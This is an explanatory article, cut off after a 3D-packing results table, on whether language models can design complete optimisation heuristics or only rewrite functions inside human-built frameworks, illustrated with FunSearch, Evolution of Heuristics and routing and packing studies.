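# Can language models design whole heuristics, or only improve parts of algorithms that people built?

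## What is the difference between designing a heuristic and tuning a part of one?

Combinatorial optimisation is the study of choosing the best arrangement from a finite but usually enormous set, such as the order of a van's deliveries, the assignment of jobs to machines, or the packing of boxes into a container. For many of these problems, nobody knows a method that is both fast and certain to find the best arrangement, so people use heuristics, which are procedures that find good solutions in reasonable time without guaranteeing the best one. Good heuristics have often taken specialists years to develop. Since about 2023, researchers have also had large language models write them, with some strong results. In the best-known systems, FunSearch and Evolution of Heuristics, people built the algorithm and the model rewrote one function inside it. Whether a model can design the whole algorithm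 is a separate question.

The standard example is the travelling salesman problem (TSP), which is to find the shortest round trip that visits each of a set of cities once, given the distances between them. Six cities allow 60 different round trips, and twenty allow about 6 × 10^16. The problem is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe, though no one has proved, that the worst-case running time of any algorithm that always finds the shortest tour grows faster than any polynomial in the number of cities. *The Traveling Salesman Problem* (Johnson and McGeoch, 1997) describes two approaches to this difficulty. One is to settle for near-optimal tours found quickly, and the other is to build exact methods that work well on the instances that come up in practice.

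For a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, finding a short route took far less time than proving that it was the shortest. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Keld Helsgaun, who wrote the leading TSP heuristic LKH, found a tour of 15,399,990 seconds' walking within an hour of receiving the data. That tour was 0.09% longer than the shortest possible one. The next day he found a tour of 15,386,177 seconds, and proving that no shorter tour exists took three months and roughly 44 years of processor time.

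### The parts of a heuristic

The simplest TSP heuristic, nearest neighbour, starts at any city, keeps moving to the closest unvisited city, and returns to the start when none are left. It can be written as a loop that scores each unvisited city, moves to the one with the highest score and repeats. This loop is the framework, meaning the human-built algorithm that surrounds a component and fixes how solutions are represented, built and improved. The component is a replaceable function inside the framework, in this case the scoring function, which returns minus the distance to a city. This framework performs greedy construction, which means it builds the solution one step at a time, takes the choice that looks best at each step and never undoes it.

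Frameworks are popular because they can keep solutions valid. Any scoring function, however bad, yields a valid tour here because the loop visits every city once.

Most serious heuristics go on to improve the solution they have built, and many follow a metaheuristic, a general search strategy adapted to a particular problem. Simulated annealing, for example, makes random changes to a solution and keeps those that improve it. It sometimes also keeps a change that makes the solution worse, with a probability that depends on how much worse and on a "temperature" setting. Sörensen, Sevaux and Glover (2017) point out in *A History of Metaheuristics* that researchers use "metaheuristic" for both the general strategy and a specific algorithm built on it. Much of the design work lies in turning the strategy into an algorithm. To use simulated annealing for cutting glass, someone still has to choose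 how to represent a cutting plan, which changes to try and how to compute their effects quickly. A complete solver, or whole heuristic, is a program with all those choices made that reads a problem instance and returns a solution.

### Six cities

Take six cities on a flat map, with coordinates in kilometres: A (6, 0), B (2, 3), C (0, 6), D (6, 6), E (10, 3) and F (12, 6). The distances are:

| | B | C | D | E | F |
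|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8.49 | 6 | 5 | 8.49 |
| B | | 3.61 | 5 | 8 | 10.44 |
| C | | | 6 | 10.44 | 12 |
| D | | | | 5 | 6 |
| E | | | | | 3.61 |

If the tour starts at A and the framework breaks ties alphabetically, nearest neighbour produces A–B–C–D–E–F–A, which is 31.70 km long. The shortest tour, A–B–C–D–F–E–A, goes round the outside of the map and is 29.21 km long.

Researchers express such a shortfall as a gap. If f is the cost of a solution and b the best known cost for that instance, then

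gap = 100 × (f − b) / b

which gives 8.5% here. A gap of zero matches the reference. A negative gap beats it, which can happen because b is often only the best anyone has found so far. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, use this formula and keep b fixed even after a run beats it. A gap therefore means little until one knows how much effort went into b.

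Nearest neighbour goes wrong at D, where it takes the 5 km leg to E and leaves F for later. Rewriting the scoring function to favour legs as close as possible to 6 km would fix that choice but spoil the first one, because the salesman would go straight from A to D. The tour would become A–D–C–B–E–F–A, which is 35.70 km long and has a gap of 22.2%.

No other function of leg length produces the shortest tour either. At A, the tour goes to B rather than D, so the function must rank a 5 km leg at least as high as a 6 km leg. At D, the tour goes to F rather than E, and a tie would go to E, so the function must rank a 6 km leg strictly above a 5 km leg. No function can do both. The tour also cannot be built in reverse, because B and E are equally far from A and the tie goes to B. A search over such functions would therefore never find the 29.21 km tour, however long it ran and whichever model wrote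 the candidates.

A designer can instead keep the scoring function and change the structure. A 2-opt move deletes two legs of a finished tour, which leaves two separate paths, and joins them the other way. A heuristic that uses 2-opt keeps making such moves as long as they shorten the tour. In the nearest-neighbour tour, the legs D–E and F–A cross. Replacing them with D–F and E–A shortens the tour from 13.49 km to 11 km, the shortest possible length. Two such moves can turn even the bad 35.70 km tour into the shortest one.

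The effect holds up on larger maps. Johnson and McGeoch report averages for random maps of 1,000 cities, measured against a lower bound that lies about 0.7% below the true optimum:

| How the starting tour is built | Excess before 2-opt | Excess after 2-opt |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,150% | 7.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 25.9% | 6.6% |
| Shortest available edge first | 17.6% | 4.9% |
| Clarke–Wright savings rule | 11.4% | 8.5% |

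A random order followed by 2-opt produces better tours than any construction rule in the table does alone. The Clarke–Wright rule, in the last row, merges round trips from a central hub. It builds the best starting tours, but they end up the worst after 2-opt. Johnson and McGeoch suspect that a starting tour can be so good that it leaves 2-opt too few defects to exploit. Someone who tuned the construction rule by itself would therefore have picked Clarke–Wright, the worst choice for use with 2-opt.

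However, the impossibility in the six-city example depends on which inputs the framework passes to the function. If the function also receives each candidate's distance from the starting city, and returns half that distance minus the leg length, greedy construction finds the 29.21 km tour without 2-opt. So a component's limits come partly from the inputs that a person chose for it, and a function that received the whole map could contain an entire solver.

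The weight of one half, however, comes from looking at a single map, and nothing so far suggests it would work on another. Researchers therefore keep held-out instances, which the designer never has access to and which are used only to test the finished program. Burke, Hyde and colleagues, in *Exploring Hyper-heuristic Methodologies with Genetic Programming*, distinguish disposable heuristics, made for one set of instances, from reusable ones, which must also work on a second set. Lv and colleagues also make the second set harder. Their TSP designers work with maps of 5,087 to 19,402 cities, and they then test the frozen program on maps of 21,215 to 47,608 cities.

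### A scale of design freedom

"The model designed a heuristic" can describe very different amounts of work. Five levels cover most of the cases.

1. **A parameter.** The code stays as it is and the designer sets numbers in it.
2. **One function in a fixed framework.** The scoring function above is an example, and so is the work of FunSearch and Evolution of Heuristics.
3. **Several components together.** The framework stays, but the designer may change parts that depend on one another. Large neighbourhood search, for instance, repeatedly destroys part of a solution and repairs it. Lv and colleagues describe a system called G-LNS that evolves the destroying and repairing functions as pairs.
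4. **A whole program behind a fixed interface.** People specify the problem, how the program receives an instance and what form the answer takes. The designer decides everything in between.
5. **A whole codebase.** The designer also chooses the data structures, the files, the tests and the order of work. When Lv and colleagues have coding agents (language models with an editor, a shell and test tools) develop a solver from scratch, they supply a problem definition, sample instances and a solution checker but no existing solver. Whatever the model learned about published algorithms in training stays available to it.

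Levels 2 and 4 can look alike in code, since in both the model writes a function that another program calls. *ATLAS* (Yazdani, Omidvar and colleagues, 2026), which presents a level 4 system, distinguishes them by whether the generated code is responsible for all the logic from instance to solution or only fills a role inside someone else's control flow. In this system, the external evaluator checks each answer and recomputes its cost but never completes or repairs one, so an infeasible answer fails. Yazdani and colleagues acknowledge that giving the model this freedom means there are far more programs to search through and many more ways for a program to break.

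The scale measures how much freedom the model has, and a higher level does not necessarily produce a better result. Lv and colleagues tested GA-EAX, a leading human-written TSP solver that breeds new tours from a population of old ones, on 21 held-out maps with an hour per run. Cutting the population from 300 tours to 100 reduced the mean gap from 2.24% to 0.014%. Four coding agents that were free to rewrite the solver did not beat that result on those maps. Any claim about what a model achieved at level 3 or above should be checked against a control of this kind, which many published comparisons lack.

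### The framework and the search loop

A language model seldom writes its best program at the first attempt, so most systems wrap it in a search loop, an outer procedure that asks for programs, tests them and decides which to develop further. People can build this loop too, and it is easy to confuse with the framework because both can follow the same basic cycle. Chacón Sartori, Rodríguez-Corominas and Blum (2026), in *From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics*, write out this metaheuristic cycle (vary something, evaluate it, accept or reject it) and note that the thing varied may be a solution, a rule or an entire program. The same few lines of pseudocode can therefore describe both simulated annealing on tours and an evolutionary search over solvers.

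A practical way to tell the framework from the search loop is to check which code runs when the finished heuristic runs on a customer's data. The framework still runs because it is part of the heuristic, while the search loop is used only during design.

The algorithmic framework and the search loop can vary independently. In one of the baselines that Lv and colleagues ran, people designed both the framework, a fixed scheduling algorithm, and the loop, an evolutionary procedure called ReEvo that rewrote a single function in that algorithm. ATLAS has no framework, but its search loop is elaborate, with an archive of programs sorted by similarity and three layers of refinement. A coding agent can do without either, since it plans its own development steps. "No human scaffold" is therefore ambiguous, and a system without a framework may still owe part of its success to a carefully built loop.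 *SimpleEvol*, a 2026 paper named after its stripped-down system, examines whether extra structure in the loop helps stronger models at all.

### Automated design before language models

Automated design is older than language models, and the older methods mostly worked at the bottom of the scale. Algorithm configuration, for example, searches for good parameter settings. One strong example of its use is Spear, a solver for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Spear has 26 parameters, which allow about 8.3 × 10^17 combinations (Hoos, 2012, *Programming by Optimisation*). *Programming by Optimization* (Hoos and Hutter, 2014) reports that Spear's original settings took an average of 787.1 seconds of processor time on a set of software-verification problems. An automatic configurator called ParamILS, choosing only among options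 that people had written, tuned Spear for that kind of problem and cut the average to 1.5 seconds.

Genetic programming reached level 2. It keeps a population of small programs stored as trees, swaps and mutates their branches, and favours the programs that perform best. According to Burke and colleagues, before it can start, people must study the existing heuristics, which can be hard, and find a framework that covers them. They must then choose the terminals (the facts about the problem that a program may use), the functions that may combine those facts, and a measure of fitness.

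In one of Burke and colleagues' case studies, also on SAT, Fukunaga noticed that the popular local-search heuristics share a template: begin with random values, pick one variable, flip it, check the formula, and repeat. Fukunaga then used genetic programming to evolve only the rule that picks the variable. Burke and colleagues remark that a rule could instead return several variables to flip together. Evolution could not have found that improvement, because the template flips only one variable at a time.

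In its review of genetic programming, *DyACE* (2026) reports that random exchanges of branches often produce code that is grammatically correct but meaningless, and that the programs grow until people can hardly read them. *LLM4AD* (Liu, 2024) adds that choosing the building blocks took a good deal of expert knowledge. A language model doesn't need a list of building blocks, because it can write code in a general-purpose language and draw on algorithms from its training data. The first systems to use this ability still placed the model's code inside a framework that people had written.

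## What does the model write in FunSearch and Evolution of Heuristics?

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, December 2023) describes FunSearch, short for "searching in the function space". The method improved on known results in pure mathematics and beat the standard rules for packing items into bins. In both cases, the model wrote one scoring function and people wrote the rest of the algorithm.

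### The FunSearch loop

A person first writes an evaluator, which runs a candidate program on chosen inputs and returns a score, and a framework, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues call a skeleton. The framework calls a scoring function, and the person supplies a first version of it. That version can be trivial, for instance one that gives every option the same score. The search loop then repeats these steps:

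1. Pick two earlier versions of the function, favouring high scores and short code.
2. Put both into a prompt as code, the worse one first, under the names priority_v0 and priority_v1. Below them, add the first line of an empty function called priority_v2.
3. Have the model fill in the body of priority_v2.
4. Run the framework with the new function inside it. Discard the function if the program crashes, takes too long or returns an invalid answer. Otherwise store it with its score.

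The numbering makes the functions look like successive improvements, and the model writes the next one. Two examples in the prompt worked better than one, but adding more helped little.

A loop like this can get stuck on variations of one early success. FunSearch therefore keeps several separate populations, called islands, which all start from the same initial program. Every four hours it clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a copy of the best program from a surviving island.

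FunSearch used Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra training on code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a slower, better one because they needed about a million samples. They thought the model used little context about the problem and described it as a source of varied, grammatically correct programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". If they were right, much of the progress came from testing and selection.

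### Cap sets

A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to zero in every position modulo 3 (where 1 + 2 = 0). The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given n, and mathematicians know its exact size only up to n = 6.

People wrote the greedy framework, which starts with an empty collection and keeps adding the highest-priority list that does not break the rule. The model wrote the function that gives each list its priority. For n = 8, where there are 6,561 lists to choose from, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs reached that size.

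A related question is how fast the largest cap set grows with n. Mathematicians measure this growth by the capacity, the least upper bound of c(n)^(1/n) over all n, where c(n) is the size of the largest cap set. The best lower bound was 2.2180 until FunSearch raised it to 2.2184 by building a larger object used to combine small cap sets into big ones. The researchers then read the winning function and noticed that it handled the twelve positions in four groups of three. Rotating the positions within any one group left the object unchanged. When they restricted the search to objects with this kind of symmetry, the bound rose to 2.2202, so most of the gain came after people had read the model's code and changed the search. The best upper bound is 2.756, which still leaves a large gap.

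### Online bin packing

Unlike a cap set, which has to be found only once, a packing rule must also work on new items, so it is a heuristic in the full sense. In online bin packing, items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin of fixed capacity before the next arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Two common simple rules are first fit, which puts each item in the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which puts it in the fullest bin that can still hold it.

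Both rules are scoring functions for the same framework. For each new item, the framework passes the function the item's size and the space left in each bin, then puts the item in the bin with the highest score.

Suppose that bins hold 10 units, that items of size 6, 5, 2, 4 and 3 arrive in that order, and that the framework opens a new bin only when no open bin has room. Let r be the space that would remain in a bin after it took the item. Best fit is the function

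score = −r

An altered function could favour perfect fits and otherwise choose the roomiest bin:

score = 10 if r = 0, and r otherwise

| Item | Best fit | Altered function |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | bin A, 4 left | bin A, 4 left |
| 5 | bin B, 5 left | bin B, 5 left |
| 2 | bin A, 2 left | bin B, 3 left |
| 4 | bin B, 1 left | bin A, full |
| 3 | bin C, 7 left | bin B, full |

Best fit needs three bins and the altered function needs two. But if the last two items had been 5 and 2 instead of 4 and 3, best fit would have filled two bins exactly, and the altered function would have needed three.

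No scoring function can pack both sequences into two bins each. In both, bin A has 4 units left and bin B has 5 when the item of size 2 arrives, so the function receives the same inputs and must make the same choice. If it puts the 2 in A, the 4 and the 3 in one sequence fit only in B, which cannot hold both. If it puts the 2 in B, the 5 in the other sequence fits nowhere. Remembering earlier items would not help, because the first three items are the same in both sequences.

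The function also cannot change an earlier placement. In the best-fit column, moving the 2 from A to B when the 4 arrives would avoid the need for a third bin. However, the function returns only scores for the current item, so it cannot move the 2.

These restrictions are part of the rules of the online problem, but they become a limitation of the framework when all the items are known in advance, as when loading a lorry. A solver could then sort the items from largest to smallest before applying best fit, which packs both sequences into two bins. A model that rewrites only the scoring function cannot add this step, because the sorting has to happen before the function is first called.

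Within these limits, FunSearch improved considerably on the two standard rules. The search began from best fit. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved one function on generated instances the same size as those in OR1, the smallest of four public datasets, and tested it on all four. They evolved another for item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, which resembles many real scheduling loads. The results below show by what percentage the number of bins used exceeded a lower bound, which is the number that even a packer who knew every item in advance would need at least.

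| | OR1 | OR4 | Weibull, 5,000 items | Weibull, 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 6.42 | 5.23 | 4.23 | 4.00 |
| Best fit | 5.81 | 4.94 | 3.98 | 3.79 |
| FunSearch | 5.30 | 2.47 | 0.68 | 0.03 |

Several of the evolved functions put an item in a fairly full bin only when it fit very tightly. Otherwise, they chose a bin that would have more space left for a larger item. This avoids small gaps that no item will fill. Other researchers later analyzed these rules to see how new they were. The human-designed baseline, best fit, was weak, since it is a single line of code.

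### Evolution of Heuristics

Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Heuristics*, developed a similar system independently and set out to make the search much cheaper. Their system, EoH, stores each candidate as a "thought", which is a short description of the idea in plain language, together with Python code that carries it out. The model writes the thought before the code. It also writes all the initial candidates, and from then on EoH uses five kinds of prompt, which it calls operators:

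- **E1** shows the model several candidates and asks for one that is as different from them as possible.
- **E2** asks the model to find the idea that several candidates share, and to build something new on it.
- **M1** asks for a modified version of one candidate.
- **M2** asks for different parameter values in one candidate.
- **M3** asks the model to find and remove redundant parts of one candidate.

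In each generation, EoH uses each of its five operators N times, tests the results and keeps the N best candidates, old or new. For bin packing, N was 20 and the search ran for 20 generations, so it made 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 queries to GPT-3.5-turbo. FunSearch had needed about 500 times as many queries.

EoH performed much better when it stored both thoughts and code. Over three runs on Weibull instances with 5,000 items, its rules used an average of 0.66% more bins than the lower bound. When Liu and colleagues removed the thoughts and evolved only code, the figure was 2.57%. Asking GPT-3.5 for 10,000 rules without evolution gave 2.44%. Replacing the model mattered less, with averages of 0.71% for Gemini Pro, 1.07% for CodeLlama and 1.41% for DeepSeek. These samples are small, and the models are now old.

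EoH's best rule also performed better than FunSearch's published rule on bin sizes outside the training set. Both rules were evolved with a bin capacity of 100. On instances with 1,000 items and a capacity of 500, EoH's rule used 2.13% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 4.50% for best fit and 6.75% for FunSearch's rule. FunSearch's rule did better on instances with 10,000 items and a capacity of 100, where it used 0.33% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 0.61% for EoH's.

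Liu and colleagues also applied EoH to the travelling salesman problem and to flow-shop scheduling, and other researchers have since tried it on 3D packing. In flow-shop scheduling, every job passes through the same machines in the same order, and the task is to sequence the jobs so that the last one finishes as early as possible. For both problems they used guided local search, a metaheuristic that improves a solution by small moves until no move helps, then alters the costs temporarily so that the search moves on. The division of work was as follows:

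| Task | What people fixed | What the model could change |
|---|---|---|
| Online bin packing | A single pass through the items in order of arrival. Each item goes to the bin with the highest score and stays there. | The score of each bin, computed from the item's size and the space left in the bins |
| Travelling salesman | Guided local search with two kinds of move, 2-opt and relocating a city, and limits of 1,000 iterations and 60 seconds | How to alter the table of distances when the search is stuck, given the distances, the current tour and a count of how often each leg has come up |
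| Flow-shop scheduling | Guided local search with two kinds of move, swapping jobs and relocating a job, and the same limits | How to alter the table of processing times, and which jobs to disturb |

For example, the function the model wrote for flow-shop scheduling picks some machines at random, finds jobs that take a long time on them, and multiplies those processing times by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2. The framework then reschedules the jobs.

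Liu and colleagues' appendix makes it possible to estimate how much of the result came from the model. It reports average gaps on 29 standard TSP maps and 11 standard sets of flow-shop instances, for the evolved functions and for comparable methods that people designed:

| | Travelling salesman | Flow shop |
|---|---|---|
| Local search alone | 4.01% | 2.20% |
| Best hand-made method of the same type | 0.36% | 0.36% |
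| EoH | 0.28% | 0.23% |

In the flow-shop column, the hand-made method uses the same framework and moves as EoH, but a person wrote its perturbation rule. It achieves 93% of the improvement over plain local search. For the travelling salesman problem, the hand-made method is KGLS, a guided local search that draws on expert knowledge of routing, and it achieves 98%. The model's function was better than the human ones, but it accounts for only the last few per cent of the improvement.

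The framework was also much weaker than the best solvers people had built. On random maps of 100 cities, LKH-3, a version of Helsgaun's solver, had an average gap of 0.011% and took about 0.1 seconds, while EoH's heuristic had a gap of 0.025% and took 4.5 seconds. Liu and colleagues chose two basic moves to show that a good perturbation function could make even a simple local search competitive.

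### ReEvo's reflection step

*ReEvo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added written feedback to the loop. A "reflector" model compares two earlier functions and writes a hint about why one did better. A "generator" model uses the hint to write a new function from the pair. The reflector then condenses the hints into longer-term advice, which the generator uses to revise the best function found. Ye and colleagues limited the search to 100 tests of candidate functions, for cases where each test takes a lot of computation. In one experiment on 100-city maps, the full system produced tours with an average length of 8.40, against 8.61 without the long-term advice and 8.64 without any evolution. The full system's advantage over sampling without evolution was larger when the prompt left out what the problem was, with average lengths of 8.96 and 9.74.

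Ye and colleagues used ReEvo in several frameworks, and the choice of framework mattered far more than these refinements of the loop. When ReEvo wrote the scoring function for greedy tour construction, the average gap on standard maps was 14.6%, clearly better than nearest neighbour (25.4%) and an older genetic-programming method (16.7%). When it wrote the penalty function inside KGLS, the gap on random 200-city maps was 0.216%, but KGLS had a gap of only 0.284% without ReEvo's changes. The two ReEvo results are only roughly comparable because the test maps differ.

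### Why designers confine the model

One reason is that a framework can keep solutions valid, in bin packing as it did for tours. In an extreme case from Liu and colleagues' ablation, a rule from a code-only version of EoH used 149% more bins than the lower bound on instances with 1,000 items. Every packing was still valid, because the framework lets the rule choose only among bins with enough room. A complete solver with an equally bad idea might lose items or overfill bins, and its score would then be useless for guiding the search.

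The code also stays short, which makes it easier for people to read. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found the symmetry in the cap set work by reading such short functions. They acknowledge that a fixed framework may rule out good programs, but found that it improved results overall. Without it, the model must also rewrite structures that people already know, and any mistake there can ruin the whole program.

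Testing a new function also usually takes little work. The framework already runs, so the loop can insert the function and score it at once, without first debugging a new program. Romera-Paredes and colleagues recommend FunSearch for problems where the evaluator is fast, the score shows small improvements, and a person can isolate the part to evolve.

These reasons still apply to newer models. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (Gestrin and Seipp, 2026) studies automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions from a starting state to a goal. In planning, a "heuristic" is a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal, so it is a component in the sense used here. The planner follows these estimates but applies only legal actions, so a bad estimate can waste time but cannot produce an invalid plan.

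Three models, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6 and MiMo-v2.5-pro, took turns writing the function in C++, and 79.1% of their attempts worked without repair. The best function solved 368 of 720 held-out tasks, against 352 for the best of 19 hand-made functions in the same planner. A run cost roughly $16 to $33 in model fees. Gestrin and Seipp used a simple greedy search throughout to isolate the effect of the function. The strongest planners combine several such functions with more elaborate searches, so these results don't compare the models' work with the best human-built system.

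### People write the solver, the model writes the scores

Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues made the most direct case for this division of labour in *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming* (2024). They used past problems from Hash Code, a Google contest in which teams of two to four had four hours to find good solutions to hard optimisation problems. For each problem, the researchers wrote a greedy solver, code to read the input and an evaluator, usually in about 200 lines of Python and at most about 400. FunSearch, now using Gemini 1.5 Flash, evolved the solver's scoring function.

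The 2018 problem was to assign rides to self-driving cars. On one large input, the researchers' initial function took the first ride that a car could complete, and scored 3.5 million points. After two hours, FunSearch had a function that scored 11.7 million. It compared all the available rides and took the one with the nearest starting point. It also accepted rides for which the car would arrive early and have to wait, which the researchers' function had needlessly rejected. A longer run reached 12.3 million with a much messier function that has many arbitrary constants and one line with no effect.

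The evolved solvers reached the top 1% in all eight qualifying rounds and beat the first-placed team in five of them. None of the human-written solvers reached the top 1% with its initial scoring function. Veličković and colleagues argue that people are good at writing the structure, but that finding a good scoring function requires a long search that a machine can do.

Some of the conditions favoured FunSearch. It evolved its functions on the public contest inputs that also determined the final score. The contest allowed this, but functions evolved this way are disposable in Burke and colleagues' sense. Gemini's training data may also have included old Hash Code solutions. Veličković and colleagues reply that the human-written solvers were new, and that reaching most of the good functions took a chain of at least 10 to 30 model calls.

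They also tried AtCoder Heuristic Contest 039, which took place after the model's release and kept its test inputs private. They evolved a function on 150 inputs they had generated and tested it on 1,500 others. They estimated that it would have finished between 9th and 17th. People still made some improvements by hand for this final test, such as running the solver with four grid sizes and keeping the best answer.

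People also did more of the work in some rounds than in others. The initial solver for 2022 was already above the 90th percentile, while the one for 2018 was below the 20th. In *Using LLMs in heuristic/marathon/optimization contests*, Petr (2024), a contest programmer at Google who had reviewed the paper, liked how it split the work. Petr saw room for better results because the solvers relied almost entirely on greedy construction, with local search on only one input and no simulated annealing. But only a person could have added simulated annealing in this setup, because it belongs to the framework.

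### Inside a strong vehicle-routing solver

Most of these experiments used simple frameworks. *Enhancing CVRP Solver through LLM-driven Automatic Heuristic Design* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead started with AILS-II, one of the best human-designed solvers for capacitated vehicle routing. In this problem, a fleet of vehicles with limited capacity must serve every customer over the shortest total distance. AILS-II repeatedly removes some customers from their routes, puts them back elsewhere, improves the result by local search and decides whether to continue from it.

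GPT-4o wrote only the rule that picks which customers to remove. People had already decided how the solver builds its first solution, how many customers it removes, how it reinserts them, which local moves it tries and when it accepts a new solution. They also supplied AILS-II's removal rule as a starting point. The best new rule picks a customer at random and removes others within a circle around it, widening the circle until it contains enough customers.

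AILS-II was already so strong that there was little left to gain. On 100 benchmark instances with 100 to 1,000 customers, the new rule reduced the average gap from 0.0702% to 0.0672%. It was significantly better than AILS-II on nine instances and significantly worse on one, with no significant difference on the other 90. A simple hand-made rule that removes a customer's nearest neighbours achieved about half that improvement, with an average gap of 0.0687%. Xie and colleagues had also used ten of the 100 instances to choose between candidate rules, so the test was not fully held out.

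The results on larger problems were more impressive. On ten instances with 3,000 to 30,000 customers, the solver with the new rule found eight solutions better than any previously known. These records reflect not only the new rule but also the strength of AILS-II and runs more than three times as long as those in the main comparison.

Other researchers have also started from a strong solver and let the model change only a small part of it. Lv and colleagues list systems that evolve parts of other leading routing solvers, and one, AutoSAT, that rewrites heuristic functions in Boolean satisfiability solvers.

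Testing a candidate at this level can take hours of computing. Xie and colleagues ran each one twice on ten instances, for three seconds per customer, so a full test took nearly eight hours. They saved time by stopping poor candidates early and by having the model predict which ones were worth testing. In *LLM-Driven Automated Algorithm Design for Large-scale VRP*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues describe a related entry to a 2026 competition on instances with 1,000 to 10,000 customers. They again evolved the removal rule inside AILS-II. They said they refined components of an existing solver because such large instances require so much computing.

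## What happened when the expert framework was taken away in 3D packing?

FunSearch, EoH and their successors all kept a human-built algorithm around the model's function. In *Re-evaluating LLM-based Heuristic Search*, Quan, Sun and López-Ibáñez (2025) removed most of it. They used EoH on a harder problem, packing boxes into containers, and had the model make every packing decision itself. Nine in ten of its first programs failed. With two kinds of help, it produced heuristics roughly as good as a simple human one, and almost all of the improvement came from better scoring functions. The set-up pushed the model towards scoring functions, so Quan and colleagues go too far when they suggest that this focus may reflect a natural limitation of language models.

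### Packing boxes into containers

The task is to pack a set of boxes into as few identical containers as possible. The boxes are weakly heterogeneous (many boxes but only a few types), in the terminology of *A comparative review of 3D container loading algorithms*. A solver can place each box in any of six orientations. A packing is valid if every box lies wholly inside its container and no two boxes overlap. At each step, a solver must choose the next box, its container, its orientation and its three coordinates.

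Two practical constraints make the problem harder. Stability requires the boxes underneath to support enough of each box's base. If the base measures l by w, and A₁, A₂ and so on are the areas where it rests on other boxes, the condition is

α × l × w ≤ A₁ + A₂ + …

where α is the share of the base that needs support. Quan and colleagues set α to 1, so no box may overhang at all. A box with a 10 by 8 base needs all 80 units of area beneath it, and one with only 60 fails. (A box on the container floor always passes.) The other constraint, separation, forbids two particular types of box from sharing a container. In the experiments, these were the first two types listed for each instance.

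The human-designed methods used for comparison are much stronger here than in FunSearch's bin-packing test. Quan and colleagues used 47 benchmark instances and included published results from 1988 onwards in their comparison. An exact solver from 2020 packs all 47 instances into a total of 689 containers, and the best human-designed heuristic, from 2012, uses 691.

### What the model had to write

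The model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models. EoH kept a population of five programs and ran for ten generations. It scored the programs on the first 20 instances and held out the other 27. If each of EoH's five prompts ran five times per generation, as in the original design, the search tried about 250 new programs, not counting repairs. EoH's bin-packing search tried eight times as many, even though the function it had to design was far simpler.

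Each program ran in Python on a single thread and had 10 seconds to pack all 20 training instances, an average of half a second per instance. In a second set of runs, the limit was 60 seconds, an average of three seconds per instance.

The model wrote a function, place_item, which a loop written by people called once for each box. Each time, the function received a list of the boxes still to pack and the position of every box already packed. It returned the type of box to place next, along with its container, position and orientation. The loop added that box and never moved it again.

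Quan and colleagues describe the task as building a complete solver, but part of the framework remained because people had already decided that the solver would use greedy construction. On the scale of design freedom, the task falls between one function in a fixed framework (level 2) and a whole program behind a fixed interface (level 4). The function still had to do far more than a bin-packing rule does.

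### Eighteen failures in twenty

Quan and colleagues first had the model write 20 programs without any help. Only two packed all the training instances. Nine crashed, typically because a long chain of conditions left some variable without a value. Seven returned impossible answers, such as overlapping boxes or a missing orientation, and two ran out of time. EoH normally discards failures like these, but here that left it with almost nothing to evolve.

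The researchers then added two supports. The first, which they call constraint scaffolding, is a set of tested Python functions that list a box's orientations and check whether a placement is valid. The model no longer had to write the geometry and could simply call these functions. The second is self-correction. When a program failed, the system sent the model the error message, a report of the broken constraints or a notice that time had run out, and the model rewrote the faulty parts. The main runs allowed up to five such attempts. A test on a new batch of 20 programs used three:

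| | Valid | Out of time | Code errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| With constraint checks | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| After one round of correction | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| After two rounds | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| After three rounds | 17 | 3 | 0 |

"Code errors" here includes invalid packings. The checks mostly turned programs that crashed or produced invalid packings into programs that were too slow. With single batches of 20 programs, the rise from two valid programs to six could easily be luck (p ≈ 0.24 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts). The fall in code errors from 16 to 4 is much too large to be luck. But the constraint checks may not explain all of the improvement, because the new prompt also told the model to divide its code into small helper methods.

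Quan and colleagues conclude that self-correction probably depends on the constraint checks, though they never tested it without them. Results from another benchmark make this doubtful. In *CO-Bench*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2025) had models write complete solvers for 36 optimisation problems, including container loading, and supplied no constraint checks. A solver passed only if it gave a valid answer to every test instance of its problem, taking at most 10 seconds on each. The pass rate of OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 36% to 56% when it could revise its best program for up to 64 rounds. Human experts with half an hour per problem reached 61%.

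The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a close relative of the model in the packing study, had a first-attempt pass rate of 14%, while OpenAI's o1 had a rate of 42%. Lv and colleagues found that by late 2026, coding agents could write truck-loading solvers from scratch that obeyed stacking, loading-order and axle-weight rules in every held-out run, although their plans cost far more than the human solver's. The failure rate of 18 in 20 is therefore weak evidence about current models.

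### How good the evolved heuristics were

With both supports in place, Quan and colleagues ran the search three times for each time limit. The table gives the number of containers used.

| | 20 training instances | 27 held-out instances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 495 | 329 | 824 |
| Evolved, mean of three 60-second runs | 444.3 | 336.7 | 781.0 |
| Evolved, mean of three 10-second runs | 443.7 | 333.7 | 777.3 |
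| Best evolved heuristic | 440 | 323 | 763 |
| Human heuristic from 1988 | 446 | 317 | 763 |
| S-GRASP, a human greedy heuristic | 437 | 325 | 762 |
| Best human heuristic | 410 | 281 | 691 |
| Exact solver | 409 | 280 | 689 |

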